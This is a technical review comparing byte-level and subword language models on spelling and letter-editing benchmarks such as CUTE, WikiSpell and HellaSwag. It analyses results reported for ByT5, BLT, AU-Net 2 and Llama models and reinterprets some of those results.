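The smallest ByT5 beat the largest mT5 on all three tasks with about a fortieth of the parameters. mT5 improved with each increase in size, while ByT5 changed little, so the gap between them on inflection narrowed from 22 points to 13.

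Comparing models with the same total number of parameters favors ByT5 at small sizes, because 85% of mT5-Small's parameters belong to the vocabulary and the model uses most of them only when a particular token appears. In the largest mT5 the share is 16%, so this can't explain much of the gap at that size. Consistent with this, ByT5 led by 7.6 points at the smallest size on SuperGLUE, a set of general English comprehension tasks, and trailed by 0.6 at the largest. ByT5 kept its advantage on the word tasks even at the largest size, though it had seen only about a quarter as much text in pretraining.

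The benefit doesn't seem to depend on ByT5's particular design either. On transliteration, a character-level Transformer from an earlier study had an error rate of 12.2%, also lower than any mT5 model's. mT5-Large needed 2.5 times as many training steps as ByT5-Large to reach its best score on this task, but on news summarization ByT5-Large needed 4.5 times as many as mT5-Large.

These tasks still differ considerably from CUTE's edits because they require knowledge of the language as well as access to a word's spelling. For example, no rule about letters turns "eat" into "ate".

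### Text with altered spelling

Xue and colleagues also damaged the input text and measured how much the scores of ByT5-Large and mT5-Large fell. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 scored 79.7%. The table shows how many points each model lost, with mT5 first. In one set of tests, the fine-tuning examples had the same kind of damage as the test examples. In the other, only the test examples were damaged.

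| Change to the text | Damage in training and test | Damage in test only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 10.2 / 8.2 | 18.3 / 11.4 |
| 20% of characters repeated one to three times | 8.5 / 4.1 | 12.3 / 5.9 |
| Capitals with spaces, as in "A N O W L" | 32.0 / 8.7 | 34.4 / 24.4 |
| All capitals | 7.0 / 1.5 | 8.1 / 1.7 |
| Random capitals | 25.7 / 1.5 | 19.2 / 5.9 |

Random capitals hurt mT5 badly because "owl" and "oWl" usually consist of different tokens. ByT5 reads bytes, so it only has to learn that each letter has a capital form. The gap between the two models is narrower for dropped characters, probably because both lose the same information.

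With spaced capitals, mT5 presumably receives the letters nearly one by one, as ByT5 does. ByT5 lost 24.4 points without training on such text and 8.7 with it, but mT5 lost about the same amount either way. Receiving separate letters wasn't enough, as with the smaller models in Amharic.

In a second task, the models had to find the answer to a question in a damaged passage and write the answer out undamaged, which involves some editing. Random capitals lowered mT5's score by 14.3 points and ByT5's by 0.2. Dropped characters lowered mT5's score by 24.0 points and ByT5's by 19.5.

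### WikiSpell and the spelling of common words

Image generators often misspell the words on signs and labels. They usually process the user's prompt with the encoder of a subword model. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) suspected that the encoder's output contained too little information about spelling. In their WikiSpell test, a model has to write a word with spaces between its letters, as in CUTE's spelling task.

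The words come from Wiktionary. Liu and colleagues ranked them by frequency in a large collection of web text and drew 1,000 test words from each of five frequency bands. For training they used 10,000 other words, 5,000 from the rarer half of the list and 5,000 chosen in proportion to frequency.

They fine-tuned T5 and ByT5 in two ways. In the first, they kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of the model, which had to spell words using the information the encoder already passed on. In the second, they trained all the parameters. They also tested PaLM, a much larger subword model, with 20 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of English words each model spelled correctly.

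| Word frequency | T5-XXL, fixed encoder | T5-XXL, all trained | ByT5-Base, fixed encoder | ByT5-Base, all trained | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 66 | 68 | 97 | 99 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| 1–10% | 69 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 62 | 98 | 99 |
| 10–20% | 73 | 91 | 96 | 100 | 70 | 97 | 99 |
| 20–30% | 68 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 71 | 97 | 99 |
| Bottom 50% | 65 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 69 | 97 | 99 |

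ByT5-Base did far better than the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, and its performance barely varied with word frequency. The task is easy for a byte-level model, which only has to copy its input and add spaces.

After full training, T5-XXL was worst at the most common words. About 87% of these are single tokens in T5's vocabulary, and since the test words don't occur in the training set, fine-tuning includes no examples of how those tokens are spelled. Rarer words consist of several tokens, some of which also occur in the training words, so the model can learn how those tokens are spelled. Full training therefore raised T5-XXL's score by 25 points on the rarest words and by only 2 on the most common.

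Large subword models do catch up in English. Liu and colleagues put the necessary size at over 100 billion parameters, but PaLM 62B spelled 97% to 99% of the words correctly in their own results. Hiraoka and Inui's results for Llama 3 8B show that the necessary size has since fallen much further.

The largest PaLM scored lower in some other languages, with 89% in Arabic and 63% in Thai. ByT5-Base scored at least 98% in all seven languages tested, even with a fixed encoder, though unlike PaLM it had been fine-tuned.

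The difference also appeared when Liu and colleagues trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder. Generators with ByT5 encoders spelled the most common words correctly at least 25 percentage points more often than those with T5 encoders, and the rarest words at least 30 points more often. The T5 versions wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of images of irregular past-tense verbs, as in "fighted" for "fought", a mistake the ByT5 versions never made. T5 evidently derives some spellings from meaning and grammar, as Sato and Sasano's experiments would suggest.

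### Unscrambling, spelling correction and word search

WikiSpell tests little more than access to letters. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, used tasks that combine letters with meaning to different degrees:

- Reversal turns "txpraa" into "aarpxt" and requires no knowledge of English.
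- Unscrambling turns "tkneti" into "kitten", so the model has to recognize a real word.
- Spelling correction turns "misspellde" into "misspelled". In a harder version, the right answer depends on the sentence: "actuall" should become "actual" in "the actuall name" but "actually" in "was actuall happy".
- Word search gives a clue and 24 letters with a word hidden backwards. For the clue "color" and the letters "augustmacaronihsilgneerg", the answer is "green". The word "english" is also hidden there and overlaps with it.

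Huang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small and ByT5-small on each task. The two models aren't well matched, because ByT5-small has 300 million parameters and T5-small has 60 million, so they also fine-tuned T5-small with its text split into single characters, either in the input alone or in both input and output. They gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

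In the table, "new tokens" means the test inputs contain subword tokens that didn't occur in the fine-tuning examples. This definition applies only loosely to GPT-3, which has a different vocabulary. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | T5-small | T5-small, characters in | T5-small, characters in and out | ByT5-small | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, new tokens | 0.3 | 17.9 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 45.0 |
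| Unscrambling, familiar tokens | 97.8 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 50.8 |
| Unscrambling, new tokens | 2.9 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 38.2 |
| Correction, artificial errors, new tokens | 63.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 78.4 |
| Correction, real errors | 44.9 | 55.6 | 25.7 | 31.3 | 73.0 |
| Correction that depends on the sentence | 36.6 | 45.3 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 78.4 |
| Word search, new tokens | 24.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 | 68.6 | 60.0 |
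| Word search, overlapping words and reworded clues | 64.1 | 51.1 | 42.7 | 57.5 | 47.1 |

T5-small unscrambled almost every word whose tokens had appeared in training and almost none of the others. ByT5's score also fell on the new words, so they must have been harder for other reasons too, but it still got three-quarters of them right. ByT5 had learned something it could apply to unfamiliar strings, while T5-small had mostly learned about particular tokens.

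When the task involved meaning, T5-small beat ByT5. It was better at correcting real spelling mistakes and slightly better at corrections that depend on the sentence. The best fine-tuned model in the table on both tests was a version of T5-small that read characters and wrote subword tokens. A version that also wrote characters did worse than the ordinary T5-small. All three versions start from the same pretrained model, so size and pretraining can't explain the differences between them. Reading characters helped, and so did writing subword tokens, perhaps because T5's knowledge of English words is tied to its tokens.

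ByT5 and T5-small made different kinds of mistakes on the hardest word searches. ByT5's answer was hidden in the letters 99.7% of the time but fitted the clue only 57.7% of the time. T5-small scored about 68% on both measures, so it was more likely than ByT5 to give a word that fitted the clue but wasn't hidden in the letters. When the clues were reworded but the hidden words didn't overlap, ByT5 scored 84.1% and T5-small scored 71.2%. Huang and colleagues think ByT5 relied on letter patterns that reveal where a word begins and ends, which are lost when words overlap.

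GPT-3 scored much higher on real spelling mistakes and on corrections that depend on the sentence, but it got fewer than half of the reversals right. Putting hyphens between the letters raised its score on reversals with familiar tokens from 46.4% to 75.8%. On unscrambling, hyphens lowered its score from 50.8% to 16.2%, possibly because the model could use less of what it had learned from ordinary English text.

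### The missing CUTE score

No study found for this report tested ByT5 on CUTE, though one may exist. Edman and Fraser, and Wang and colleagues, trained new byte-level models for their CUTE tests instead.

To make ByT5 faster, *MrT5* (Kallini, Murty and colleagues, 2024) added a gate that discards some of the bytes after the first few encoder layers. By then, the remaining positions can hold information about the discarded bytes. The model was about as accurate as ByT5 on character-level tasks, with sequences up to 75% shorter.

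Kallini and colleagues also ran a test that resembles CUTE's deletion and substitution tasks. They trained models with just 15 million parameters from scratch on strings of random letters. An ordinary Transformer that read its input letter by letter correctly removed all the vowels from 99.9% of strings and replaced every "ABC" with "D" in 99.8%. With enough examples, even a model this small can learn these edits when it sees each letter. But each model learned only one operation and worked only with random strings.

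## Byte and subword models pretrained alike and tested by prompting

Two teams that include Meta researchers have tested whether pretraining on bytes is enough to make a model good with letters, without the fine-tuning that ByT5 needed. Each team trained a byte-level model and a subword model of about eight billion parameters from scratch on the same text, then gave both the same prompts from the CUTE benchmark. In one study, the byte-level model averaged 54.1% and the subword model 27.5%. In the other, they were almost level, at 37.8% and 38.5%. Both byte-level models spelled very well but were poor at inserting, deleting and swapping letters. Much of the gap in the first study probably arose because the subword model gave answers in the wrong form.

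### The Byte Latent Transformer and a matched Llama 3

Pagnoni and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens of text and code, or about 4.5 trillion bytes. One was a Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The other was a new subword model with the architecture and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 family.

BLT's patches averaged about 4.5 bytes, roughly the length of a Llama 3 token, so the main Transformer took about the same number of steps in both models. Both models also used the same total training computation. On seven standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, BLT averaged 61.1% and the subword model 60.0%, so neither was much stronger overall.

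BLT has more parameters than the subword model if its large tables of embeddings for short byte sequences are included. Pagnoni and colleagues leave these tables out of their count. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, include them and get 10.55 billion parameters for the released model, which they list as "BLT 7B". The two models still match in computation, because looking up an embedding takes almost none.

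Pagnoni and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a released model trained on about 16 times as much text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CUTE. Asterisks mark the four tasks on which guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | BLT, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1.1 | not given | 99.9 |
| Inverse spelling | 30.1 | 3.6 | 99.9 |
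| Letter containment* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| Similarity in spelling* | 43.1 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| Letter deletion | 34.6 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| Letter insertion | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Letter substitution | 0.4 | 1.2 | 48.7 |
| Letter swapping | 2.6 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| Word containment* | 55.1 | 21.6 | 73.5 |
| Similarity in meaning* | 65.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| Word deletion | 75.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 |
| Word insertion | 33.5 | 63.3 | 31.2 |
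| Word substitution | 16.4 | 6.8 | 72.8 |
| Word swapping | 20.1 | 4.1 | 21.0 |
| Average | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |

BLT spelled nearly every word correctly and was just as accurate at combining letters back into words. It also got about half of the letter substitutions right, while the matched subword model almost never did. On letter deletion and insertion, the two models scored about the same. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the task is to add "z" after every "n" in "not". BLT correctly wrote "nzot", while the subword model wrote "znotz". But BLT got only 7.6% of insertion items right, so this example isn't typical.

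It's unclear why BLT improved so much on substitution and hardly at all on deletion. Both tasks require a model to find every copy of a letter, and the subword models in earlier studies generally did better on deletion.

BLT also did little better than chance when asked whether a word contains a letter or which of two words is closer in spelling. Subword models also struggle with containment, perhaps because they must first reconstruct the letters, but BLT receives the letters directly. Part of the difficulty may be learning how to answer the question. BLT's main Transformer may also be unable to use the letters well because it works on patches, as Edman and Fraser argue.

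The subword model was 19.4 points better at deleting words and slightly better at inserting them. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that editing words isn't straightforward for a byte-level model, but they expect models to find it easier to go from letters to words than from words to letters.

### Where the 26.6 points come from

CUTE's average weights all 14 tasks equally, so each task adds a fourteenth of its difference to the overall gap. BLT leads by 98.8 points on spelling and 69.8 on inverse spelling, which together contribute (98.8 + 69.8) / 14 = 12.0 points. The table breaks down the rest of the gap in the same way.

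| Tasks | Sum of BLT's leads | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and inverse spelling | 168.6 | 12.0 |
| Letter substitution | 48.3 | 3.5 |
| Letter deletion, insertion and swapping | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Letter containment and similarity in spelling | 65.2 | 4.7 |
| Five word tasks and similarity in meaning | 79.5 | 5.7 |
| All 14 tasks | 371.9 | 26.6 |

The two spelling tasks account for nearly half of the gap. The four letter-editing tasks contribute only 4.2 points, mostly from substitution.

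Letter containment contributes 4.0 points because accuracy rises from 0.0% to 55.9% with BLT, but random guessing would score 50% on this task. Wang and colleagues correct for guessing in their own CUTE results by converting an accuracy a to 2a − 1, with a minimum of zero. The same correction would reduce BLT's 55.9% to 11.8% and the task's contribution to 0.8 points.

The tasks that don't involve letters contribute 5.7 points, mainly because BLT did much better at replacing words. Word replacement is one of CUTE's control tasks, and access to letters doesn't readily explain BLT's lead on it. If a model can't replace one word with another, its failure to replace letters is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the letters.

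### Signs of answers in the wrong form

The subword model scored 0.0% on letter containment, almost certainly because it wrote something that the scoring script didn't recognize as "yes" or "no". A model that couldn't do the task would still get about half of the items right by guessing or by always answering "yes". To get every item wrong while answering "yes" or "no", it would have to identify the right answer and give the opposite one.

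The same must be true of Llama 3.1, which scored zero on three of the tasks with two possible answers. In Edman and colleagues' original study, all but one of the models scored between 76% and 93% on one of these tasks, similarity in meaning. Pagnoni and colleagues leave Llama 3.1's spelling score blank. The 20.0% average they report for it implies a spelling score of about 58%, but Llama 3.1 8B spelled 99.8% of the English words correctly in Edman and colleagues' later tests.

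Llama 3.1 8B's other scores differ just as much between Pagnoni and colleagues' study and the English part of EXECUTE. The next table shows both sets of scores and repeats BLT's.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, Pagnoni and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, EXECUTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter deletion | 34.3 | 56.1 | 35.9 |
| Letter insertion | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Letter substitution | 1.2 | 39.3 | 48.7 |
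| Letter swapping | 2.4 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Word deletion | 84.5 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Word insertion | 63.3 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Word substitution | 6.8 | 94.1 | 72.8 |
| Word swapping | 4.1 | 60.4 | 21.0 |

The two benchmarks use different words and examples, and the two teams may have tested different versions of Llama 3.1. Even so, Llama 3.1 replaced words correctly 94.1% of the time in one test, so its score of 6.8% in the other probably understates its ability. Measured against Llama 3.1's EXECUTE scores, BLT's lead on letter substitution shrinks from 47.5 points to 9.4, and BLT falls 20 points behind on letter deletion. Llama 3.1 had far more training, so this isn't a fair comparison of bytes with tokens, but it does show that the subword scores in Pagnoni and colleagues' study are a poor guide to what subword models can do.

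Pagnoni and colleagues instead argue from Llama 3.1's low scores that information about letters must be hard for a subword model to learn, since training on 16 times as much text didn't help it catch up with BLT. But Llama 3.1 also did worse than the model from the smaller training run on word containment, similarity in meaning, word substitution and word swapping. More text is unlikely to have made it worse at all four tasks, so a problem with the form of its answers is a more plausible explanation for the low scores.

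Base models, which have only been pretrained, are prone to this problem. They have learned to continue text rather than carry out requests, so after a question they may write another question, or explain the answer instead of giving it. CUTE's exact-match scoring counts all of these as errors. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training both models to follow instructions before testing them.

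But being a base model can't be the whole explanation. Edman and colleagues describe the models in their original study as instruction-tuned, but their links for Llama 3 lead to the base versions. If they tested those versions, then a base Llama 3 can answer CUTE's prompts. BLT was also a base model, and it received the same prompts as its subword counterpart.

Where a prompt stops may affect a subword model more than a byte-level one. Minixhofer and colleagues explain that where a token ends depends partly on the characters that follow. A prompt that stops in the middle of a word or after a space can therefore end in a token that seldom precedes the right answer in ordinary text, and the model may continue strangely. CUTE's original prompts stop after an opening quotation mark, which could cause similar trouble where the vocabulary has tokens that join a quotation mark to the letters after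 it. A byte-level model doesn't have this problem. If this contributed to the low scores, byte input did give BLT a real advantage, but in reading prompts rather than in knowing or editing letters.

Pagnoni and colleagues used CUTE's published prompts for every model and acknowledge that other prompts might help the subword models. But formatting can't account for every error. When asked to swap "h" and "a" in "that", the subword model wrote "that", which is correctly formatted but wrong. Subword models can also score far above 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues measured 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, which is larger and much newer.

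### Choosing an ending for damaged text

Pagnoni and colleagues also used HellaSwag, which avoids the problem because the model doesn't write an answer. The task is to choose which of several endings best continues a passage, and they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the endings. They damaged the passage, the endings or both, in ways similar to those used earlier for ByT5, and averaged the results.

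| Text | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | BLT, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Capitals with spaces | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |

BLT led the matched subword model by 1.5 points on undamaged text and by an average of 8.2 points on damaged text. Byte input therefore seems to help, though much less than the CUTE averages suggest. Llama 3.1 came within a point of BLT on average and did better on spaced capitals. So a subword model can make up most of the difference on this test, but Llama 3.1 took 16 times as much training text to do so.

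BLT's advantage over the matched model was smaller still on pronunciation. After five worked examples, BLT correctly converted 13.0% of written words into phonetic symbols, compared with 11.8% for the matched model and 18.9% for Llama 3.1. ByT5 had a large lead over mT5 on a similar task, but only after fine-tuning.

### AU-Net 2 and its subword counterpart

Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) made the other matched comparison in *From Bytes to Ideas*. Their AU-Net (autoregressive U-Net) is a hierarchical byte model that can group text into words and then into groups of words. The version they tested on CUTE, AU-Net 2, has one stage for bytes and one for words.

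The three-layer byte stage first uses attention to add information about earlier bytes to each position. The model then passes only the vector at each word boundary to the word stage, which has 32 layers. To return to bytes, the model copies each output of the word stage to every position in the next word, applying a different transformation at each position. It also adds the vectors from the byte stage, so that details of spelling can bypass the word stage. It then predicts the next byte.

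Videau and colleagues trained AU-Net 2, with 7.9 billion parameters, and a subword model with 7.5 billion on the same 200 billion tokens of mostly English web text. The subword model used Llama 3's tokenizer, as did the subword model in Pagnoni and colleagues' study. AU-Net 2 used about a quarter more computation than the subword model. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each design, so neither was trained with settings chosen for the other.

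AU-Net 2 matched or beat the subword model on standard tests. It scored 79.1% to the subword model's 77.2% on HellaSwag, and 80.0% to 74.5% on a set of easy science questions. The table shows both models' CUTE scores.

| Task | Subword, letters | AU-Net 2, letters | Subword, words | AU-Net 2, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 91.5 | 97.3 | none | none |
| Inverse spelling | 80.6 | 91.7 | none | none |
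| Containment | 66.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| Deletion | 16.4 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Insertion | 9.6 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Substitution | 7.6 | 12.3 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| Swapping | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Similarity in spelling or meaning | 40.6 | 48.1 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

AU-Net 2 averaged 42.7% on the eight letter tasks, compared with 39.3% for the subword model. Over all 14 tasks, the subword model was slightly ahead, at 38.5% to 37.8%. The 14-task averages are calculated from the individual task scores because the word-task averages that Videau and colleagues report don't match those scores.

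Videau and colleagues see a trade-off in which byte-level models are better with letters and subword models are better with words. They were surprised that the subword model spelled so well without seeing any letters. The subword model was ahead on all five word tasks, though AU-Net 2 was better at judging similarity in meaning.

The models are effectively tied on letter insertion and letter swapping, because with around 1,000 items per task, chance alone can easily produce a two-point gap between scores near 10%. AU-Net 2's leads on letter deletion and substitution and the subword model's lead on letter containment are unlikely to be due to chance. Another training run of either model could still give somewhat different results.

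The subword model was 6.9 points better at saying whether a word contains a given letter, even though it has no access to letters. It had a similar lead of 8.6 points on word containment. AU-Net 2 therefore seems to be worse at containment questions in general, which may hide any benefit it gets from its access to letters.

AU-Net 2 was also about as bad at editing words as at editing letters. It deleted words correctly 20.6% of the time and letters 22.3% of the time, and inserted words correctly 6.5% of the time and letters 7.8% of the time. The larger subword models in EXECUTE, by contrast, inserted words almost perfectly but hardly ever inserted letters correctly. AU-Net 2's main difficulty seems to be with the operation itself, since it did poorly even though the units were visible in its input.

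Spelling may be easier for AU-Net 2 than editing words because the model splits text into patches at spaces. Each letter of "t h e r e" counts as a separate word, so the model can run its 32 large layers once for every letter it writes. An edited word such as "thebreb" is a single patch, so the smaller byte stage has to determine most of the letters. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Why the gap is so much larger in one study

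The two studies differ most clearly in how well their subword models spelled. Pagnoni and colleagues' model spelled 1.1% of the words correctly and Videau and colleagues' spelled 91.5%, although both used the same tokenizer and the second was trained on only a fifth as much text. Pagnoni and colleagues' model is unlikely to have learned so much less about spelling from more text, and much more likely to have failed to produce the letters in the expected form.

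If Pagnoni and colleagues' subword model had matched Videau and colleagues' on just three tasks (spelling, inverse spelling and letter containment), its average would have been 42.3% instead of 27.5%, and BLT's lead would have been 11.7 points instead of the reported 26.6. This is only a rough illustration, because the two models aren't interchangeable, but a problem with the form of the answers is easiest to see on these three tasks.

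Substitution accounts for most of the remaining 11.7 points. BLT led by 48.3 points on replacing letters and 56.4 on replacing words, which together add 7.5 points to the average. In one of Pagnoni and colleagues' examples, BLT correctly replaced "and" with "internet" in a short sentence, while the subword model repeated the sentence unchanged. A lack of access to letters can't explain this failure, since the task was about whole words. Whatever caused it may also explain some of BLT's lead on replacing letters.

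The byte-level models also differed from each other. BLT got 48.7% of the letter substitutions right and AU-Net 2 got 12.3%, but BLT was also far ahead on replacing words (72.8% against 21.2%) and deleting them (56.1% against 20.6%). BLT had five times as much training text, including code, and probably became better at working out a task from four examples. The two designs also divide computation differently between bytes and larger units, which may have contributed to the gap.

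The AU-Net 2 comparison is the better guide to spelling, because its subword model evidently responded to the prompts as intended. The byte model scored 5.8 points higher on spelling and 11.1 points higher on inverse spelling. The comparison is less informative about editing, because both models got fewer than a quarter of the letter edits right on every task and may have been too weak for byte access to make much difference.

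### Byte-level models beside a stronger subword model

Minixhofer and colleagues ran CUTE again on several released models and got 52.3% for BLT, close to the 54.1% that Pagnoni and colleagues reported, so BLT's score seems reliable. But Olmo 3 7B, a subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored higher, at 56.9%. They used an Olmo checkpoint from before instruction tuning, so this is further evidence that a subword model doesn't need such tuning to get a reasonable score.

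Two other byte-level models of similar size also scored below Olmo 3. TFree-Hat 7B, a hierarchical byte model, scored 54.2%. EvaByte, a flat model with 6.5 billion parameters that runs every layer on bytes, scored 50.8%, so that design doesn't guarantee a high score without training on such tasks. Olmo 3's lead was larger on EXECUTE, where it scored 55.1%, compared with 46.3% for BLT, the best of the three byte-level models.

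At about one billion parameters, the results were more mixed. BLT scored 37.6% and OLMo 2, a subword model, scored 27.5%. Two versions of H-Net, a hierarchical byte model that learns where to divide the text, scored 17.4% and 24.2%. However, BLT's byte-sequence embeddings bring its "1B" version to 4.53 billion parameters, about three times as many as OLMo 2 has.

These models were all trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that models learn about characters mainly through scale (more parameters and more training text), and that byte-level models need less scale to do so. On this view, Olmo 3 did better because it had probably learned from much more text than the byte-level models. This is hard to check because the amounts aren't public for all of the models, but it fits the damaged-text results, in which Llama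 3.1 nearly matched BLT after far more training.

### MegaByte and bits per byte

MegaByte, a hierarchical byte model with fixed-length patches, appears to have no published CUTE score. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, a year before CUTE existed. Pagnoni and colleagues cite its paper as one of several that use bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

To calculate it, researchers add up the model's cross-entropy loss over a text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next unit. They then divide by the number of bytes and by ln 2, which converts the result to bits:

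bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A model that gives every correct byte a probability of one half scores 1 bit per byte. One that guesses evenly among all 256 values scores 8, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

According to Pagnoni and colleagues, Yu and colleagues showed that MegaByte could match subword models at one billion parameters and 400 billion bytes of text. Pagnoni and colleagues also trained their own models with fixed patches of four and six bytes, but these predicted text less well than subword models trained with the same amount of computation and the best ratio of model size to training text. Every other way of forming patches that they tried worked better than fixed lengths.

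Videau and colleagues also list a MegaByte model with 1.1 billion parameters, which scored 38.9% on HellaSwag. Their own subword models of a similar size scored 63.6% and 70.2%, depending on the amount of training. They took MegaByte's figures from earlier work, so this isn't a matched comparison.

Bits per byte and HellaSwag scores are weak evidence of how well a model edits letters. Most bytes in ordinary text belong to familiar words, and a model can predict them well without having to write a string like "thebreb". BLT and its subword counterpart were nearly equal on standard tests, but their reported CUTE scores were 26.6 points apart. MegaByte's fixed patches might even make editing harder, because inserting one letter shifts every later letter to a different position in its patch. But without a CUTE score or a similar test, there is no good evidence on how well MegaByte handles letters.

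## Byte and subword models trained on the same character tasks

BLT and AU-Net 2 received every letter as input and still failed most letter edits, perhaps because they had not been trained on them. Wang and colleagues trained both byte-level and subword models on letter edits before testing them. At every size from 200 million to three billion parameters, the byte-level models got more than 99% of the edits right, while the subword models got between 3% and 41% right, depending on the edit and the size.

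### How Wang and colleagues trained the models

Wang and colleagues trained a flat byte-level model and a subword model from scratch at each of five sizes. The two models at each size have the same number of layers and the same width, but the subword model has more parameters because its output vocabulary has 49,152 tokens instead of 256 bytes. In the smallest pair, the byte-level model has 207 million parameters and the subword model has 256 million.

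At each size, both models trained on the same text collection, ClimbMix, for the same number of steps. The smallest models took 50,000 steps and the largest took 100,000. In an ordinary step, the byte-level model processed about a million bytes and the subword model about 262,000 tokens, which cover slightly more text.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a mixture of conversations, exam questions, school mathematics and CUTE-style tasks. Each test prompt asked for only the final answer, so the scores are for answers given without written-out steps.

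Wang and colleagues don't state how many CUTE-style examples the mixture contained or whether it shared any words with the test. Shared words would probably have helped the subword models more, because those models could have learned the spelling of each shared word, while the byte-level models can get the spelling directly from the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest models. Asterisks mark scores that Wang and colleagues adjusted for guessing.

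| Task | Subword, 200M | Byte, 200M | Subword, 3B | Byte, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 51.7 | 99.8 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 59.9 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter containment* | 67.2 | 99.2 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Letter insertion | 17.3 | 99.7 | 31.5 | 99.8 |
| Letter deletion | 24.1 | 99.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Letter substitution | 17.2 | 99.5 | 32.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter swapping | 4.0 | 99.5 | 18.0 | 100.0 |
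| Word containment* | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Word insertion | 97.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Word deletion | 96.7 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Word substitution | 98.1 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Word swapping | 94.2 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

A byte-level model with 200 million parameters inserted letters almost perfectly, while BLT and AU-Net 2, with about eight billion parameters each, did so correctly less than 8% of the time. The small model was trained on the tasks and the larger two were not, but the larger two also have a different, hierarchical architecture. Still, a small model can clearly learn these edits when it can read individual letters and is trained on the tasks.

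The byte-level and subword models scored almost the same on the word tasks, with little sign of the trade-off between letters and words that Videau and colleagues had seen. Both kinds of model seem to have learned to edit words through training, but only the byte-level models seem to have learned to edit letters in ordinary words.

### The same edits on random strings

Wang and colleagues also tested every letter task on random strings such as "bdj", which a subword tokenizer splits into short pieces. Edman and colleagues had used such strings with models that weren't trained on the tasks. The next table compares the subword models' scores on letters in real words, letters in random strings and whole words in sentences.

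| Operation and model size | Real words | Random strings | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 200M | 17.3 | 79.4 | 97.6 |
| Insertion, 3B | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| Deletion, 200M | 24.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Deletion, 3B | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Substitution, 200M | 17.2 | 80.6 | 98.1 |
| Substitution, 3B | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.4 |
| Swapping, 200M | 4.0 | 59.3 | 94.2 |
| Swapping, 3B | 18.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 |

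The largest subword model inserted letters correctly in 95.1% of the random strings, so it had learned the operation. It failed on most real words because it couldn't apply the operation to letters inside longer tokens. A general inability to write meaningless text can't explain these failures, because the correct answers for the random strings are meaningless too.

Part of the difficulty with swapping came from the operation itself. The smallest subword model swapped letters correctly in only 59.3% of the random strings, while the byte-level model of the same size scored 99.9%. Some of the subword model's errors may still come from letters hidden inside tokens, because a tokenizer can join letters even in a random string.

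The subword models did worse on real words than on random strings, and a pull toward familiar spellings does not seem enough to explain this. Such a pull should also have made the byte-level models worse on real words, but after training, the smallest one inserted letters correctly in 99.7% of real words and 99.9% of random strings. Familiarity may still add to the subword models' difficulties.

Gaps in spelling knowledge don't fully explain the subword models' errors either. The largest subword model spelled 81.8% of the real words correctly but inserted letters correctly in only 31.5% of real words. If spelling the word and performing the insertion were the only sources of error, and those errors were independent, its insertion accuracy should have been about 0.818 × 0.951 = 78%.

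A likely reason is that the spelling task lets the model write one letter at a time, so it needs only the next letter at each step. To add an "l" after every "t" in "little", the model has to find both copies of "t" and choose tokens that may each cover several letters of the answer, "litltlle". The late recovery of a token's letters that Hiraoka and Inui observed probably makes this harder.

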